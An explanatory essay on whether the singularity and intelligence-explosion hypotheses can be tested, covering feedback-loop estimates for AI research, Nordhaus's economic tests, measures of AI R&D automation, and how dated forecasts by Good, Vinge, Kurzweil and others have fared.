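The rate of progress can double without self-sustaining acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress must speed up about 2.5 to 3 times to double the overall rate, because growth in training compute, which also drives progress, has not sped up. By the formula for a loop below the threshold, a loop of strength 0.6 would eventually multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by 2.5, and one of 0.67 would multiply it by 3. METR's result is therefore close to what Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.6 would predict.

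The acceleration took only about a year, which could point to a stronger loop, since the multiplier builds up gradually. The acceleration could also come from a single large improvement in the models' abilities, which would raise the rate once and have less effect as new ideas got harder to find.

Cotra expects the process to compound. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this guess to about ten times as much because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to every researcher living through ten days in one, which is worth much more than having ten times as many staff. She writes that if such gains keep growing with each new model, a naive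 extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The reported gains are not clearly growing fast enough for that. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in March and a 12-fold gain around the beginning of November. For this tripling to meet the 15% threshold, the models could have improved by no more than about eight index points in that time. At twice the earlier pace of 14 points a year, they would have improved by about 16 points in seven months, and the reported gain would have grown by only 7% per point. This calculation cannot rule out a crossing, because it compares two sets of unreliable self-reports and assumes that Anthropic's index uses the same scale as Epoch AI's. It does show that a doubling of progress is ambiguous, because the threshold depends on the ratio between the gains in productivity and capability, and both were larger.

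METR's findings weaken the strongest version of the argument about chips. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 in the earlier example, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. That would probably not be enough for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.7, however, unlimited labour could raise research effort about fivefold, and Anthropic would not have reached that limit yet. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore thinks that a bottleneck could still appear later.

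Davidson also believes that better models are adding more research labour than he had expected, and that research effort may be producing slightly more progress. He treats this as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips. He thinks that question "still could go either way". Even if progress did not keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

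## Whether the hypothesis can be tested

It is not yet known whether AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips, but Cunningham and colleagues have specified what to measure and which result would mean yes. The singularity hypothesis as a whole is much less clear. In the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012) asked contributors to turn it into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture". Their questions included what exactly the hypothesis claims and what could refute it.

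### Do the accounts share a claim?

Eden and colleagues found that writers disagreed about what would cause the singularity, how long it would take and whether it would produce intelligent machines or enhanced humans. Some writers described an event, others a period, and some thought there had been singularities before. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) repeated the 2012 volume's conclusion that this lack of consensus "casts doubt whether the notion of *singularity* is at all coherent", but replied that all careful accounts combine superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity, or turning point, in human history. He thought they differ mainly because they describe two scenarios, one in which machines overtake people and another in which people use technology to amplify their own intelligence.

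Two writers could accept all three shared features and still not agree on any observable prediction. In Eden's account, the discontinuity can last a few hours or several decades. The quantity that accelerates can be intelligence, computing per dollar, economic output or the flow of energy through each gram of matter. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones on a cosmic scale. He and Eden could therefore watch the same events and disagree about whether a singularity had happened.

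Proponents of the singularity hypothesis disagree with one another, so anyone who wants to test it has to choose a version first. Their disagreement does not make any one of their claims incoherent. Biologists, for example, test claims about particular species even though they disagree about what a species is.

### The charge of faith

In a chapter of the 2012 volume, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that belief in the singularity rests on faith. They hold that belief in a momentous future event is respectable only if it rests on direct perception or on a valid argument whose premises are at least probable. The best argument they found was Chalmers's, which goes from human-level AI to AI above human level and then to superintelligence.

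They argued against its first premise in three steps. First, the premise was not certain, because human minds might calculate things that no ordinary computer can. Second, nobody could see human-level AI coming. A sharp toddler of 2012, they wrote, made "a mockery" of any machine that tried to use language, and no machine could turn the mathematical description of a function into a program, even for functions from an introductory course. Third, the premise was not even probable, because computers were already so fast and still failed at such tasks. They added that believers had never explained how a superhuman machine would differ from a human mind. In their view, greater speed was not enough, and believers would have to show that the machine could compute different functions.

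The evidence about language and programming has since reversed. Current models hold long conversations and write most of the code at the leading laboratories. This evidence supports the first premise but does not establish the other two. In a reply printed with the chapter, Michael Anissimov also objected that there was no good reason to think human brains exceed the limits of ordinary computers.

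Vinge also replied, writing that pure deduction is not much use outside mathematics, so people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks. His example of the missing difference was a machine that passes a demanding version of the Turing test and runs much faster than a person. Bringsjord and his co-authors would not have accepted speed as the difference, but their standard is too strict. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time can compute any function that a computer can, so by their standard no computer is better than a person at anything.

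The charge was fairer when applied to people who were confident in the later premises. In 2012 there was almost no evidence about whether machines that could do research would make research accelerate, and anyone who gave a firm date for the result was claiming much more than they knew.

### Predicting that nobody can predict

Vinge's claim that people cannot foresee what will happen after superintelligence arrives raises a different problem. Eden and colleagues compare this barrier to the event horizon of a black hole, from which no information escapes. If nobody can predict anything beyond that point, every outcome would seem to fit the hypothesis equally well.

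Chess offers an answer. Anyone can predict that a much stronger player will win without being able to predict the moves. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that software improvements to Stockfish, an open-source chess program, added about 675 points to its Elo rating between 2013 and 2026. By the Elo formula, a player who is D points ahead can expect an average score per game of:

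1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. For D = 675 the expected score is 0.98, so the 2026 version should take about 98 points from a 100-game match against the 2013 version. Its moves are harder to predict than its score, because a person who could reliably name its next move could play as well as it does.

This works because the rules of chess define winning. Someone who doesn't know what a superintelligence is trying to do can predict that it will probably succeed, but not what the world will look like afterwards. They can also still predict some other things, such as that its signals will not travel faster than light. The barrier to prediction is therefore only partial, and its effect on forecasting can be measured. Suppose forecasters can now beat simple extrapolation up to five years ahead. If that range shrank to one year as machines improved, this would support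 Vinge's claim. If detailed forecasts kept coming true for decades after a superintelligence appeared, he would have been wrong.

### What would count against each meaning

The nine meanings that Sandberg collected differ greatly in how easily they could fail.

| Meaning | Is there a quantity to measure? | Is there a mechanism? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Yes, but proponents choose different ones | Yes, progress supplies the means for more progress | The growth rate of the chosen quantity stays flat or falls for decades |
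| Self-improving technology | Yes, the time or cost of each improvement | Yes, better tools | Improvements take longer even as the tools get better |
| Intelligence explosion | Partly; algorithmic efficiency has a unit, intelligence does not | Yes, the feedback loop | AI does all the research, and progress still slows unless people add chips |
| Emergence of superintelligence | No, but a ranking against human experts is enough | None of its own | A stated deadline passes without one |
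| Prediction horizon | Not in Vinge's version; forecasting accuracy could serve | Partly, lesser minds cannot follow greater ones | Detailed forecasts stay accurate long after superintelligence arrives |
| Phase transition | No | Mostly analogies with biology | Nothing, until someone describes the new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Yes, population and economic series | Yes, growing connections bring instability | The predicted period passes without a change of regime |
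| Inflexion point | Yes, progress along an S-curve | Yes, a limit on what there is to discover | Growth keeps speeding up well past the predicted midpoint |
| Infinite progress | Yes | Yes, in the equations | The quantity is still finite after the predicted date |

The phase transition is the weakest as a scientific claim. Sandberg calls its main model "largely qualitative" and points out that the transition is undefined until someone models the parts that are supposed to combine. Infinite progress is the easiest to refute, as the 1960 population forecast showed.

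Sandberg's equation gives the speed of progress as r(K − X)X, where X is what people know, K is everything there is to know and r is a constant. Progress is fastest at the inflexion point, when X reaches half of K. Until X is a substantial share of K, the curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so observers can confirm the inflexion point only after progress has begun to slow.

### Testing the shape of the curve

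Researchers can also test directly whether progress follows a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbolic one, to four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, scored how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

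Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines predicted those three best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data were not enough to determine which kind of growth was under way. The fourth measure, from a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained models for those conditions. The result favours a one-time change of method over a continuous runaway, but it does not rule out the hyperbolic curve.

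*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes estimating the strength of feedback instead of fitting a whole curve. It defines that strength as the elasticity of the speed of progress to capability, the exponent φ in the general growth equation. A claim of a singularity requires a period in which φ is above 1 and no physical or economic limit holds back growth.

Researchers can estimate the exponent more precisely when their data cover a wider range of capability. Suppose the true exponent is 1.1 and they can measure the change in speed to within 10%. After capability has doubled once, their estimate could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.24, so they can't tell whether the exponent is above 1. After ten doublings, the range is 1.08 to 1.11. The exponent also depends on the scale used to measure capability, so the test needs a quantity with a real unit, such as algorithmic efficiency.

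The framework's test for ruling out a singularity requires an exponent of at most 1 in every period. Researchers can establish this only for past periods, so the claim that there will never be a singularity is as hard to test as the claim that there will be one some day.

### Nordhaus's tests of the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear in official statistics. He modelled an economy with a fixed amount of labour and computers that improve by 10% a year. If computers can replace workers easily enough, they take over a growing share of production, and economic growth accelerates even though the computers improve at a steady rate. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, growth in his simulation became explosive after about 70 years. He set the threshold for a singularity at economic growth of 20%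 a year.

The model implies six things economists should see on the way to a singularity. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated the tests for these with newer US data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's update |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Unclear | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | No | No break from recent levels |
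| Capital earns a rising share of income | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, because the ratio might fall instead |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Yes | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss more and more productivity growth | No | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus extended the trend in capital's share and found that it would not reach the level needed for takeoff in his model until about 2100. He concluded that the singularity "is not near". The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* treats the same results as evidence against the model, since most of its predictions were wrong about the direction of change. Both readings are possible because the model has no deadline, so the absence of a predicted change can mean either that the theory is wrong or that it is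 too early to see the change.

The dropped capital–output test shows another weakness. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, while the Stanford researchers think it may rise at first but eventually fall as each machine produces more. If either result fits the hypothesis, measuring the ratio cannot test it.

Stanford's full list has 12 indicators. Two give strong evidence of an economic transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is higher than in 80% of simulations in which its trend stopped in 2010, and as strong evidence if it is higher than in 95%. If nothing had changed since then, two or three of the 12 would still count as mild or strong evidence by chance. The actual total of six is higher, but the indicators overlap, and the two strong ones continue upward trends that began before modern AI. The lab sees "no decisive evidence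 of transformation at present".

One of the neutral indicators bears directly on self-replication. It measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to capital instead of labour, counting the whole supply chain. If machines made electronics with no human work at any stage, the share would be 100%. It has been flat or falling slightly.

Productivity growth is the most closely watched sign. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), the probability that the United States had entered a period of high growth was 57% judging by output per hour of work, but only 21% by a measure that also allows for the equipment workers use. The Fed's researchers point out that the same model would have been inconclusive in 1997, when a boom had already started. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the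 Data* rejects the comparison with the 1990s, because rising output led that boom, while falling hours of work lead the present gains. Even a repeat of the 1990s would be far below growth of 20% a year. Economic tests can confirm a transformation well after it starts, but they are poor at detecting a feedback loop still confined to a few laboratories.

### Measuring the automation of research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that come closer to measuring the self-improvement loop. Some are experiments, such as comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others draw on a laboratory's records of how many researchers it has, how they spend their time, what share of the research budget goes to computing, and which actions AI may take without human approval.

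No single measure is reliable. If a laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on computing, AI may be replacing researchers, or the laboratory may just be running bigger experiments. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together.

Experiments on how much AI helps people get harder to run as AI becomes more useful. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower, and it began a larger experiment that August. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered the new data unreliable because more and more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would understate its benefits.

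Most of these measures also lack a threshold that would confirm or refute the hypothesis. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published figures on productivity and on AI's role in development, but has proposed no threshold at which it would limit its work. The paper's concern is safety, but the lack of a threshold is equally a problem for testing the hypothesis. Cunningham and colleagues' condition does have a threshold, and their rough estimate puts the loop below it. To improve the estimate, they ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research budgets, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

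A carefully worded test can still be ambiguous. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029, and defined this by the growth of effective compute over two years. Some participants' explanations suggested they had understood the question differently.

Researchers can also measure the pace of discovery from public records, without surveys. METR used such records to look for a change of pace in 2026. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Mathematics had probably accelerated, though METR found this hard to measure, and its count ended before the Navier–Stokes proof. But none of seven data series on algorithms, including the training time of a small language model and the strength of the chess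 program Stockfish, showed a clear acceleration.

The algorithms matter most for an intelligence explosion, so this is evidence against a strong loop in public research. It is weaker evidence about the leading laboratories, which may keep their best methods secret. Claims of secrecy can be used to explain away missing evidence, but outsiders can check them if a laboratory lets them in, as Anthropic did with METR this autumn.

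### Forecasts with dates

A date makes a forecast easier to test only if the forecast also describes what should happen by then.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Could it clearly fail? | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, historian, 1909 | The acceleration of history reaches its limit in about 2025 | No, he named no event to look for | The date has passed |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Yes | Missed |
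| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Yes | Four years left |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2001 | Hardware as powerful as the human brain by 2010 | Only with an agreed figure for the brain | True on low estimates, false on high ones |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2002 | A machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Yes, under written rules | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in about 2045 | Partly | Open |
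| Ben Goertzel, AI researcher, 2007 | The singularity by about 2016, given a coordinated effort | No, the effort never took place | The date has passed |
| Thomas Kwa, 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research in about 2032 | Yes, with a rule for counting the 99% | Open |

Vinge was unusually careful to date his prediction. According to Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Because AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for decades, he added fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, but he will have been wrong about the later date if 2031 begins without a machine that clearly surpasses people across most kinds of thinking.

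Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is the most precise, because he bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor under detailed rules. Three judges must each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. Without such rules, the two sides could argue about whether a machine had already passed the Turing test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

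Kurzweil's date of 2045 is harder to judge, because he calls the singularity a "rupture in the fabric of human history", and historians could dispute for decades whether one had occurred. He also predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. That forecast can be tested if "powerful" means calculations per second, as in his own arithmetic, but not if it means intelligence, which has no unit. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he has also been reluctant to turn his ideas into forecasts of economic growth, although growth would be one of the easiest things to check.

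Kwa's forecast, listed in METR's *Notes*, comes from a model with only eight parameters. The forecast doesn't cover history or human affairs, so it is much easier to test.

### Have the claims been reworded or sharpened?

Some proponents have moved towards weaker claims. Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. When Clark announced in October that the singularity had begun, he meant only that science was speeding up. That may be true, but it is a different claim from Vinge's and does not fulfil his forecast.

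Sceptics have changed their standards too. Eden points out that people once treated chess, quiz shows and image recognition as serious tests of machine intelligence, then stopped being impressed when machines passed them. In 2012, Bringsjord and his co-authors cited machines' inability to hold a conversation or write simple programs as evidence that human-level AI was not coming. A sceptic who now dismisses both abilities as unimportant should explain why they mattered then.

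In their work on feedback loops, by contrast, Cunningham and colleagues replaced Good's certainty about an intelligence explosion with a condition that can turn out false, and they named the data that would show whether it holds. But their claim covers much less than Good's. A laboratory could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in a year when the economy grew by 2% and most people's lives hardly changed.
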